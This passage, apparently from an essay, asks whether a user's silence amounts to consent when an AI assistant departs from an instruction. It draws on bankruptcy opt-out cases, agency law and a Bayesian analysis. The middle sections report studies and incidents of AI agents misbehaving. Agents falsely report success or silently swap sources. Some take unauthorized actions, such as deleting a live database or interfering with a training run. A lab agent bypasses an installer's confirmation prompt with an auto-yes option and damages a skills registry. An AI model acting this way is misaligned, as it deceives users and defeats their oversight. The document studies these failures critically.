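A well-designed opt-out form does much better. The *Pat McGrath* ballot gave a deadline, April 7, 2026. Ticking a box is easy, and a creditor who ticks it doesn't normally lose any part of the payout. (One ballot in *Smallhold* was worse, because it offered no way to vote for the plan without granting the release. Goldblatt took the complaint that this was coercive seriously, but held that the US trustee had raised it too late.)

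Simmons requires the silent person to know that silence will be taken as an answer, and delivering a letter to the right address does not guarantee that they know. He would agree with Rosenthal that silence can be real consent, unlike Goldblatt, who wants some affirmative step. On Simmons's account, a creditor who reads the notice, likes the plan and deliberately doesn't return the form has consented, but a creditor whose form was recycled unopened has not, however much they stood to gain.

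So Simmons's conditions support the principle behind *Container Store* but not its application to everyone who was sent a form. When a court has to decide about thousands of people at once, this favours *Smallhold*, because the court can't tell which of them read the form. Simmons's chairman could see that everyone at the table was awake, but someone who posts a form can't see whether it is read. How much that matters depends on how many recipients read what they get.

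### How many people read notices?

According to Restructuring GlobalView, the airline in the *GOL* case sent notices to 2,603 creditors who had no vote because the plan left their rights intact. The post office could not deliver 69 of the notices. Only 14 creditors returned the form, and 11 of them opted out. More than 2,500 creditors therefore apparently received a notice and did nothing.

The returns don't show what share of readers objected, because we don't know how many people read the notice. Of the 2,534 people who were sent it, 14 replied, and 11 of those refused. The share of readers who refused could be anywhere from under one in 200, if everyone read the notice, to nearly four in five, if only the 14 who replied did. The upper figure is probably too high, since people who want to refuse have more reason to return a form than people who don't.

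The creditors who could vote returned far more of their forms. GOL sent them 688 ballots and notices and got 617 back, of which 323 opted out. But one creditor submitted 166 of those 323, and nominees acting for investors submitted the rest, so the figures are weak evidence of how many separate people read the papers and decided for themselves.

According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), the bankruptcy judge whom Cote reversed took the significant number of creditors who voted and opted out as a sign that the notice had been adequate. Their responses do indicate that the notice reached them, but not that it reached the creditors who sent nothing back, whose consent is in doubt.

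Class actions show that recipients can respond in larger numbers. In *Shutts*, about 3,400 people opted out and 28,100 stayed in, so roughly one in nine of those who could be reached refused. The US Supreme Court took this as evidence that the right to opt out was more than a formality. That rate seems to have been unusual. In *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation*, Eisenberg and Miller (2004) found that, on average, fewer than one per cent of members opted out of the class actions they studied from 1993 to 2003.

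Researchers have directly measured how often people read online terms, which opt-out rates don't measure. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) used the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

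*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* reports an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which 543 university students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three quarters of them skipped the privacy policy with a quick-join option. The terms of service would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Almost all agreed, and 98 per cent missed clauses that would have passed their data to the US National Security Agency and required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

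These studies probably understate how many creditors read a bankruptcy notice. Software shoppers and students have little at stake, whereas a creditor may be owed a lot of money and employ a lawyer to read the post. A one-page form with a bold heading is also easier to understand than a licence agreement. But the studies do show that people can click "agree" without knowing what they have agreed to. That is a problem for Goldblatt too, since he defended the returned ballot by comparing it to that kind of click.

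## How often do AI agents deviate without saying so, and do users notice?

GOL's creditors received a notice in the post, but when an AI agent departs from an instruction without saying so, the user can find the change only in the work itself. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often agents leave such departures out of their reports. A few also tested how often people notice them without help.

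### False reports of success

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks that no agent could fully complete as asked. In the simplest kind, the user attached a file and asked a question about it, but the researchers had disabled the tools for reading it. An honest agent would report that it couldn't open the file. Kimi-K2 failed to report this in 97.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1, the best model on this test, in 27.5 per cent. Instead, the agents guessed or simulated an answer and presented it as if it came from the file.

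In another kind of task, the agent could quietly change its source, as it could with the weekly digest. The file the user named was unreadable, but a readable file beside it had a similar name and contained a plausible answer. GLM-4.5 used the second file without mentioning the switch in 90 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.1-405B rarely did so. In other tasks, the agent was told to download a document and analyse it, but had no means of downloading anything. Some agents wrote a document themselves, saved it and reported a successful download.

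Guo and colleagues call this deception, which they define as any case in which the final report implies more success than the record of the agent's actions supports, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. The rates don't show how often this happens in everyday use, because every task contained an obstacle. Some tasks required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which left little room to admit a problem. Strict formats made the behaviour more common. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own, and all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the obstacles were ordinary, such as a broken tool or a missing file, and nobody had encouraged the agents to lie. A prompt meant to prevent the behaviour reduced it only a little.

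Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 newer models with downloadable weights as personal assistants that make bookings and cancel subscriptions. Programs played both the user and the company's website. In some cancellation tasks, the website tried to keep the customer with a guilt-inducing message, a special offer, an option to pause and an exit survey. Of the attempts at these tasks, 440 ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those (42 per cent) the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. A real user who believed that would have no reason to complain until the next charge.

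The 42 per cent pools all the models, so models that failed to cancel more often count for more in it. Liu also ran the models with their extended reasoning switched off or set low. The models reported ordinary bookings much better. The three largest Gemma 4 models almost never left out the name, the price or an extra, although GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 10 per cent of bookings.

Liu's simulated users had also given agents a standing instruction to ask before sharing two particular personal details. Agents shared such a detail without asking in 22 per cent of episodes. The report the user asked for covered only the purchase, so Liu's measure of truthful reporting doesn't show whether the agents mentioned what they had shared.

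Agents sometimes report their own deviations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for failures in simulations, and most of the models that interfered with a training run without permission told the team about it. Wang and colleagues recount how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and only afterwards told the founder that it had done so "without permission".

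### What users remember noticing

Users' accounts are plentiful, but they cover only what somebody noticed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. The search found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled delegated work in a way the user didn't expect, and these described 6,623 failures. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 per cent of the failures, departed from the expected plan in 11.5 per cent, and misreported their own actions in 10.3 per cent. One agent reported updating 15 files, and its user later found that it had not updated one of them. The percentages come from complaints, and people tend to post about what annoyed or surprised them.

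Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. Users often didn't mention failures they had noticed until written examples reminded them. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered its user too much, 13 had experienced the problem themselves, but nobody in the survey had brought it up unprompted.

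The participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 categories. These ratings are opinions, and the survey didn't test whether participants actually noticed failures. Only 5 of 17 participants said an agent had ever bypassed a security control on them. Agents may rarely do this, or users may rarely find out, and we can't tell which from a survey.

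### Planting a deviation to see who finds it

A user who doesn't complain about the preprints may not have opened the digest. They may also have read it without noticing the preprints, or noticed them and let them pass. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know that a deviation occurred and watch what the user does.

The most direct test so far is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks with written requirements. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. In one of these, the code should have subtracted refunds from a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored the refunds.

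Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were usable results. The researchers traced the other 43 through the participants' messages, test runs and edits:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
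| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Very few participants failed to look. In 33 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, the participant had made some further check and missed it. The table provides less evidence about whether participants knowingly accepted defects, because the four who recognized a defect and left it unfixed may have tried to repair it and failed.

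People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks. If the agent had asked whether the code was all right, most would presumably have said yes.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so this result is tentative. It fits what a user told the researchers in an earlier interview, that once the AI seems to be doing a good job, "then I become mindless". The digest user had similarly received two weeks of correct digests before the first preprint arrived.

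The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so 28 in 71 is not a general rate of detection. People may also check more carefully in a laboratory, wearing eye-tracking glasses, than they would at home, although one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

People miss many of an AI agent's mistakes even when looking for them is their only job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three small studies of a web-browsing agent. In the last one, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were right. They had a record of its steps and could look things up themselves. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they again caught 13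 of 24, but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A fuller account of what an agent did can therefore reassure people without helping them find its errors.

The first of the three studies also recorded people who noticed a problem and let it pass. One participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another had asked for all the recipes of a certain kind and noticed that one of the six was missing, but thought five was "probably good enough". In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of an aquarium's youth ticket and made up an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed. The researchers had encouraged everyone to think aloud, so they could tell who had let a problem pass and who had missed it.

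Few studies measure detection rates directly, as these do. The experiments also last only one session, so they don't show whether a user who misses a change will notice it weeks later. Benchmarks such as Liu's can't provide this evidence, because the simulated user is a program that answers the agent's questions and doesn't have to notice changes.

### When the agent asks first

Many agents ask permission before they act, which should make deviations easier to notice. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. These included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each permission prompt described the action in plain language.

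One group, which had to approve every action, allowed 94 per cent of the actions that the day's tasks required and 40 per cent of the seven extra ones. They weren't just clicking yes, even though they took only about eight seconds per decision. In a second group, a model let some routine actions through and referred the rest to the user, and people approved 46 per cent of the extra actions. The third group first wrote general rules about what the assistant could do, and mostly chose to have it ask each time. When it asked, they approved 67 per cent of the extra actions. That figure is not quite comparable with the others, because anyone who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it.

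Yan recorded what people clicked but not why. Someone who approved an extra action may have welcomed it, or may not have realized that it went beyond the task. People seem to have at least considered what the action was, since 88 per cent of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Approval figures that developers have published from real use are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove it, because careful users would also accept 93 per cent of prompts if that share were sensible.

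Some users turn the approval prompts off. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Anthropic concedes, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the change may come from settings, because Claude Code asks for approval by default and people adjust this once they know the product. An interruption shows that a user saw something they wanted to stop or change, but the other 91 per cent of turns include some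 where nothing was wrong and some where the user wasn't watching.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed practitioners about whether they read an agent's permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. The survey roughly separates people who read the requests from people who don't, but it doesn't measure how often careful readers miss something. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different.

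### Mistaking a remark for approval

To reduce prompt fatigue, Anthropic uses a second model to judge whether the user has authorized what the agent is about to do. When Anthropic tested this model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the model let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but treated something from earlier in the session as permission. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model took this to cover overwriting the change's recorded history. In other cases, it relied on the user's approval of a similar action.

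Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the second model, partly because the agent might argue that the user had "implicitly approved" the action earlier.

The agent in the university lab made the same mistake when it took "continué" as permission to install a tool the lab had rejected. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed the incident from system logs, so the timing of events is unusually clear. Six hours earlier, the agent had recommended "immediate installation". The principal investigator later forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked whether there were any insights from the day. The agent then presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem, and the investigator's "continué" came straight after.

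The installer paused for confirmation. The agent reran it with an option that answers yes automatically, bypassing the one prompt that might have reached a person. It then installed a package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. The agent's written guidelines were contradictory. It was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". The logs contain no comparable incident from the previous two weeks, and a single case can't show how common such misreadings are.

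The investigator noticed after 12 minutes, asked "Wait, what are you installing?" and told the agent to stop. It did, but the investigator had noticed only part of the damage. About 18 hours later the lab's second agent, whose job was oversight, found and removed the machine-wide package. It missed the 107 unauthorized components and the damage to the registry of the first agent's skills, which the installation had overwritten, removing all 17 original entries. A forensic review uncovered both problems some days later. Until then nobody at the lab had objected to the damaged registry, because nobody knew about it.

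## Has a user who never noticed a deviation approved it?

The people at the university lab did not approve the damaged registry by failing to complain about it. The user in Case A of the digest example, who never saw the preprints, is in the same position. Cases B and C are harder because the user could have looked in Case B and did look in Case C.

The closest legal doctrine is *ratification*. A principal ratifies an agent's unauthorized act by accepting it afterward, and the law then treats the act as authorized from the start. Deborah DeMott, the reporter for the American Law Institute's current summary of agency law, describes two conflicting aims in *Ratification*. One is to hold principals only to what they consented to, which requires them to know all the material facts. The other is to be fair to the people the agent dealt with.

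### Case A: the user never saw the preprints

Both sides of the English dispute over *Peyman* would find no waiver by a user who never noticed the deviation, since even the decision's critics require a person to know the facts. American agency law also requires knowledge. The notes to California's model jury instructions (CACI) quote a 1959 decision that ratification is "essentially a matter of assent", so a principal must know the facts whether the approval is spoken or implied.

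Even warm thanks from a user who never noticed a deviation would not amount to approval. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small customer-service agents learn from how customers ended their conversations. Another AI model played the customers, who could not see the database in which the agent did or failed to do the work. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and said that was all they needed, although the agent had not finished the job. A separate model read the customers' reactions and picked out the conversations that seemed to have gone well, and the agents trained on those each night.

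That model correctly identified how customers reacted, but 80 per cent of the conversations it picked were failures. Over 30 days, the larger agent's average success rate on airline tasks across three runs fell from 25 to 2 per cent. A customer's thanks cannot provide information the customer never had, and silence provides even less. Kongsilp's system did not count silence as a verdict.

### Case B: the user did not open the log

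The assistant recorded the change in a log. The argument that the user approved it is that people who can check and don't should bear the consequences.

A US federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007). Talk America, a telephone company, had posted a revised contract on its website, with new charges and a clause requiring arbitration. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Amending Terms of Service* (2007), Douglas, a customer, did not visit the website for four years and knew nothing of the new terms. The court held that people have no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed their contract. It added that Douglas would have had to compare "every word" of the new contract with the old one to find the changes (quoted by Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, 2007). A user who opens the assistant's log has a similar but smaller problem,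 because the log may list forty papers and the user has to remember the instruction and work out which papers break it.

North Carolina's model jury instruction, N.C.P.I.-Civil's *516.15 Agency—Ratification* (2019), starts out equally protective of the principal, who need not investigate what an agent has done or even make reasonable inquiries. But jurors may find that the principal knew the facts if a person of ordinary intelligence would have inferred them. If the digest had described one paper as "under review", the user would have had a clue, and leaving the log unopened would be stronger evidence that the user approved the deviation.

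The best authority for holding this user to the change is probably the Iowa Supreme Court's *Miller v. Chatsworth Savings Bank* (1927). Under *Miller*, a person who ratifies must either know the material facts or be willing to take the risk that their information is incomplete. A user who writes "use whatever sources you like, I won't be checking" has taken that risk. Leaving a log unopened doesn't show the same willingness, because a user who believes the assistant is following the instruction doesn't think there is a risk to take. The user in Case B has therefore not approved the preprints, unless something made them suspect a change or they had agreed to accept whatever they didn't check.

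### Case C: the user had forgotten the instruction

This user saw the preprints and knew what they were, but had forgotten telling the assistant not to use any. Under *Peyman*, that is not a waiver. Critics of *Peyman* would probably treat the forgotten instruction like the clause that Ensor skim-read, and hold the user to it. *Miller* also seems to support the critics, since it does not require a person who ratifies to understand the legal effect of the facts.

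But this user's mistake is about a fact, not about legal effect. Suppose an agent signs a lease after being told not to sign any. A principal who knows this, but doesn't realize that keeping the keys will make the lease binding, is mistaken about the law. A principal who has forgotten the instruction is missing the fact that made the signature unauthorized. It is hard to knowingly accept an unauthorized act without remembering the instruction it violated. The critics could answer that people should remember their own instructions, which is fair for something the user typed yesterday, but less so for one of thirty instructions from the spring.

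People can also look at a change and not recognize it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and some defended the rejected answer. One participant had picked an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

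Wu's participants had no stake in these answers, and users may remember their own instructions better. Still, the experiment suggests that a user could read the digest, enjoy it and give good reasons for liking the preprints without having decided to drop the instruction.

In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), which DeMott discusses, a Colorado appeals court was similarly careful about what a person had accepted. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. Knowing this, the client applied to a state fund that compensates clients, which paid him $25,000. The opposing insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the money. The court would not find that he had without further investigation, because nothing he had signed connected the payment with approving the settlement. Likewise, a user who keeps reading the digest has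 not connected it with the instruction.

So the user in Case C has not approved the deviation either. But their silence, unlike the silence in Case A, shows that the preprints didn't bother them enough to complain.

### The case for holding users to their silence

All three results so far favour the user, and an assistant's developer could reasonably object that delegation is worthless if the user has to check everything. If silence never counted as consent, the developer might say, assistants would have to ask for consent at every decision. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, warns that asking this often would probably fail as cookie banners have, with people clicking out of habit.

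Users also choose how closely to look. Someone who saves an hour a week by not reading the digest carefully should perhaps accept some of the consequences. Otherwise they could enjoy the preprints for months and complain only when one turned out to be wrong. Under the North Carolina instruction's rule against this kind of speculation, a principal who stays silent to see whether an unauthorized share purchase makes money has ratified it.

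Finally, an assistant can judge only by what it sees, and it gets no reply from either a contented reader or a person who deletes the digest unopened. Several critics of *Peyman* accepted this argument for judging people by outward signs.

Each of these arguments has some merit but supports less than it seems to. The burden of constant questions is a reason to let assistants decide what the user has left open, but this user had not left the choice of sources open. The rule against speculation applies only to principals who have learned the facts. People who choose not to look closely usually do so because the work has been reliable. They are relying on the assistant to follow the instruction, so it would be odd to treat their choice as permission to ignore it.

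The argument from outward signs overlooks how much the assistant can see. Notting Hill Genesis had no way of knowing what Ensor understood about his contract. The assistant can check its own work against the instruction, and it can see how little it gave the user to notice. (An assistant that has lost track of the instruction can't do this, but then it isn't relying on the user's approval either.)

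The law also aims to be fair to the people with whom the agent dealt, who may have turned down other deals because they thought the principal had agreed. That aim doesn't help the assistant either, because no outsider has relied on the user's silence about the digest. Only the assistant, which departed from the instruction, would benefit from treating that silence as approval.

### How much silence proves

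A user's silence might be good evidence that they approve, even if it isn't itself approval. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) state in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that silence is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. They use Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would see the teapot even if it existed, so the fact that nobody has seen it isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

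People seem to reason roughly this way. In an experiment with 325 participants, a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister than when it was a junior member with no role in finance, who might not have known the answer.

Historians have the same problem when a chronicler fails to mention an event. In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Milstead describes a method that multiplies the probabilities that the author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived. If each is 0.9, the chronicler's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, that probability rises to less than 0.6.

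For a user, the relevant steps are noticing and objecting. Let *a* be the chance, before any silence, that the user approves of the change. Let *n* be the chance that they notice it, and *d* the chance that a disapproving user who notices will object. Suppose that approving users never object. An approving user is then certain to be silent, while a disapproving user is silent with probability 1 − *nd*. Bayes' rule gives

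P(approves, given silence) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *nd*))

It is easier to see with 1,000 users, of whom 500 approve, and with *d* at 0.8:

| Chance of noticing (*n*) | Users who object | Users who stay silent | Chance that a silent user approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 960 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 800 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 640 | 0.78 |

In Case A, *n* is zero, so silence doesn't change the estimate. If fixing a defect counts as noticing and objecting, the 28 fixes out of 71 in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues put *nd* at about 0.39. Silence would then raise an estimate of 0.5 only to 0.62.

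There is good reason to keep *d* below 1. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that people who recognize a problem with a chatbot often give vague feedback or too little. One participant held back because they were still learning from the chatbot's answers. The product *nd* may be low in ordinary use. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimate that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 per cent of failed ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

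The starting value of 0.5 favors the assistant, because the user had said "only peer-reviewed". If *a* starts at 0.1 because of that instruction, silence from a user with a 0.9 chance of noticing raises it to only 0.28, so the user still probably disapproves.

The formula assumes that users who approve never object, which is fairly safe, but it also assumes that they never say they approve. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng et al., 2015) studied people teaching simple behaviours to a virtual agent. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually gave no response to mistakes. In only 6 sessions did the trainer usually punish mistakes and give no response to correct actions. In most sessions, silence was therefore a sign that the agent had got something wrong.

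Suppose users who notice a change say so 80 per cent of the time if they approve of it, and object 20 per cent of the time if they disapprove. If *n* is 0.9, silence then lowers the chance of approval from 0.5 to about 0.25. Digest readers aren't trying to train anything and probably give less praise, so the original formula should fit most of them better. It would be a poor fit for a user who wrote "great, thanks" in each of the first two weeks and stopped in week three.

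### Eight weeks of silence

Eight silent weeks look like much stronger evidence than one. Whether they are depends on who is doing the looking.

Suppose *a* is still 0.5, *d* 0.8 and *n* 0.1, but every user has a new one-in-ten chance of noticing each week. The probability that a disapproving user stays silent is then 0.92 in any one week and 0.92⁸, or about 0.51, over all eight. The chance that a silent user approves rises to about 0.66 after eight weeks and would be nearly 0.99 after a year.

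Suppose instead that one user in ten always looks and the rest never do, so the overall chance of noticing in any given week is the same. Of the 500 disapproving users, 50 look. Forty of them object in the first week, eight more in the second, and nearly all 50 have objected by the end of the eighth. The other 450 never object because they never look. The chance that a silent user approves is then about 0.53, and it is no higher after a year.

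The later weeks add almost nothing because they repeat the first observation of the same people. A user who didn't open the log in week three probably has a reason that still holds in week ten, such as not knowing where the log is. Real users fall somewhere between the two models, but reading habits tend to last, so the lower figure is the safer guide for something like a log.

Reluctance to complain can also last. Suppose everybody looks every week, but one in five users who disapprove never complains. Then the estimate can never rise above 0.83, however long the silence lasts.

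Agency law treats repetition similarly. DeMott cites a comment in the current *Restatement* that says an agent may consider the principal's acquiescence in similar past acts when working out what the principal wants. The comment applies to acts the principal *knew* about. By that test, eight weeks of preprints the user never saw give the assistant no more reason to continue than one week did.

### Contentment is not permission

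Suppose the assistant knows that 95 per cent of people who read such digests like preprints. This is better evidence than silence, and the assistant can predict that this user would probably be content. But it still doesn't have permission, because the user hasn't made a decision. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, a principal ratifies by making a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of the events.

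Under German law, DeMott explains, when an agent makes a contract without authority, the other party can demand to know whether the principal ratifies it. If the principal doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal. DeMott mentions no exception for contracts so good that almost anyone would have said yes. The drafters of a set of European contract principles once tried the opposite rule, under which silence ratified the contract, but later reversed it.

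This matters even when the user would be happy, because instructions are most useful to people whose wishes a good guesser would get wrong. The 95 per cent figure describes readers in general, and people who write "only peer-reviewed" are telling the assistant that they are different.

A user who likes preprints may still dislike *unlabelled* ones. If they believe every paper in the digest has passed peer review, they might forward it to colleagues without checking, or quote a finding more confidently than they otherwise would. If asked, they might happily agree to include preprints, and would then read them differently.

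The chance of at least one wrong prediction also grows with each change. If an assistant makes twenty changes, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of pleasing the user, the chance that all twenty do is about 36 per cent.

Making the best of a deviation does not mean approving it. DeMott gives the example of an agent who lends out the principal's money without authority. The borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a bankruptcy claim to recover the money. The principal has treated the loan as real but has not excused the agent. A user who finds a preprint in a report due that evening and leaves it in may be doing much the same.

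### When a good guess is enough

An assistant sometimes has to act without permission, and a good guess can then be a reasonable basis for acting. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that agents could learn what a user wants and ask only before departing from it. They say that where to set the threshold for asking is an open question.

The answer depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose an extra preprint gives one unit of benefit to a user who wants it, and does ten units of harm to one who doesn't and ends up citing it. Including it is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the user wants it is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and both 0.66 and 0.53 are well below that.

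An assistant can also be justified in acting without permission when the expected cost of waiting is higher. Suppose a user has told an assistant never to spend money without asking, and is on a long flight when the registration of their business's web address is about to lapse. Renewing costs $12 and losing the address could cost thousands, so even a modest chance that the user would want it renewed is enough to justify paying. The assistant has a reason to act because waiting is expensive and it can't reach the user, not because the user has been silent. That reason covers only this payment, since the assistant can ask about the next one after the plane lands.

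The digest has no such deadline. If the assistant thinks a preprint is worth including, it can leave the preprint out this week and ask the user, who loses at most a few days.

Sometimes an assistant is guessing what an instruction means. Suppose a user asks for "only peer-reviewed" sources, and a journal charges $40 to read a reviewed paper whose authors have posted a free earlier version. An assistant that cites the published paper and links to the free copy can reasonably think it is following the instruction, since specialists have checked the research. It could be wrong, because reviewers may have made the authors change their conclusions. But it is trying to do what the user asked, and it doesn't need the user's silence to justify the link.

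## Must an AI report a deviation before treating silence as consent?

In Case D of the digest example, the first line of the digest reported the change and the user didn't reply. In Case E, the user replied, but only to ask for shorter summaries. Silence could be stronger evidence of consent in these cases than in the first three, provided the assistant had told the user enough to agree to the change. Since at least the 1870s, English judges have been deciding how much human agents must tell the people they act for, mostly in disputes about commissions.

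### What human agents have to disclose

Suppose a collector sends an agent to an auction to bid for a cello, and the agent notices a repaired crack in it. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work. The agent must therefore mention the crack, even if the collector never asks. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code also requires an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed.

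The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions (section 8.09) and allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal (section 8.06). If the agent wants to sell the collector a cello of her own, for example, she must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact she knows or should know that would reasonably affect his judgment. She can leave a fact out only if he has shown that he already knows it or doesn't want to know it.

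The collector must also consent to this particular sale, or to a specified type of sale that he could reasonably expect. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) treats consent as having no effect unless it is this specific and the agent has made the disclosure. A general "do as you think best" would not let the agent sell him her own cello.

Section 8.06 is about loyalty, so it doesn't strictly cover the digest, where the assistant broke an instruction. The section is strict partly because an agent with something to gain has a reason to distort the facts, and the assistant has no financial stake in a preprint. But disclosure also tells people what they are agreeing to, which they need to know even when the agent means well. Just as the collector can't agree to buy the agent's own cello if he thinks it belongs to a stranger, a user who thinks every paper is peer-reviewed can't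 agree to preprints.

The exception for people who don't want to know also applies to AI assistants. If a user writes "swap sources when you need to, and don't bother telling me", the assistant doesn't have to report each swap.

### Half-secret commissions

An agent may also disclose too little for the principal to give informed consent. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), a broker arranged an £8,000 loan for borrowers who were paying him a substantial fee, and the lender paid him another £240. The borrowers had signed a document stating that "in certain circumstances" the lender paid commission to brokers. Lord Justice Tuckey thought the payment could not be a secret once they knew it might happen. But he held that they had not given informed consent, because unsophisticated borrowers would need to know the amount to appreciate that their broker had a conflict of interest.

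Lawyers call this a *half-secret commission*. For eighteen years English law treated it more leniently than a fully secret one, which counts as a bribe. The UK Supreme Court ended the distinction in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). It held that an agent with a conflict of interest needs the principal's fully informed consent, and that partial disclosure "has never been enough".

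The courts did not require agents to disclose everything. In *Anangel*, a case reported in 1990, shipowners knew that shipbuilders were paying the naval architect who negotiated for them, but not how much. The judge held that the exact figures were not material because the payments were ordinary and had not affected the price of the ships. In *Imperial Mercantile v Coleman* (1873), a company director told his colleagues that he was receiving a commission, but not that it was much larger than usual, and the House of Lords held that he had told them too little. The shipowners would have guessed the amount about right, but the director's colleagues would have guessed far too low.

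Sir George Jessel held in *Dunne v English* (1874) that an agent must disclose the material facts and can't just mention having an interest in a purchase and leave the principal to inquire further. A digest that opens with "sources may vary" gives the user even less information than such a mention would.

*Hopcraft* soon affected another case. According to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court boosts consumer firms eyeing business energy claims*, Expert Tooling knew that its electricity supplier, Engie, would pay its broker a commission, but not how much. Engie added the commission to the price of each unit. The High Court rejected Expert Tooling's claim to recover the money, and the Court of Appeal largely agreed.

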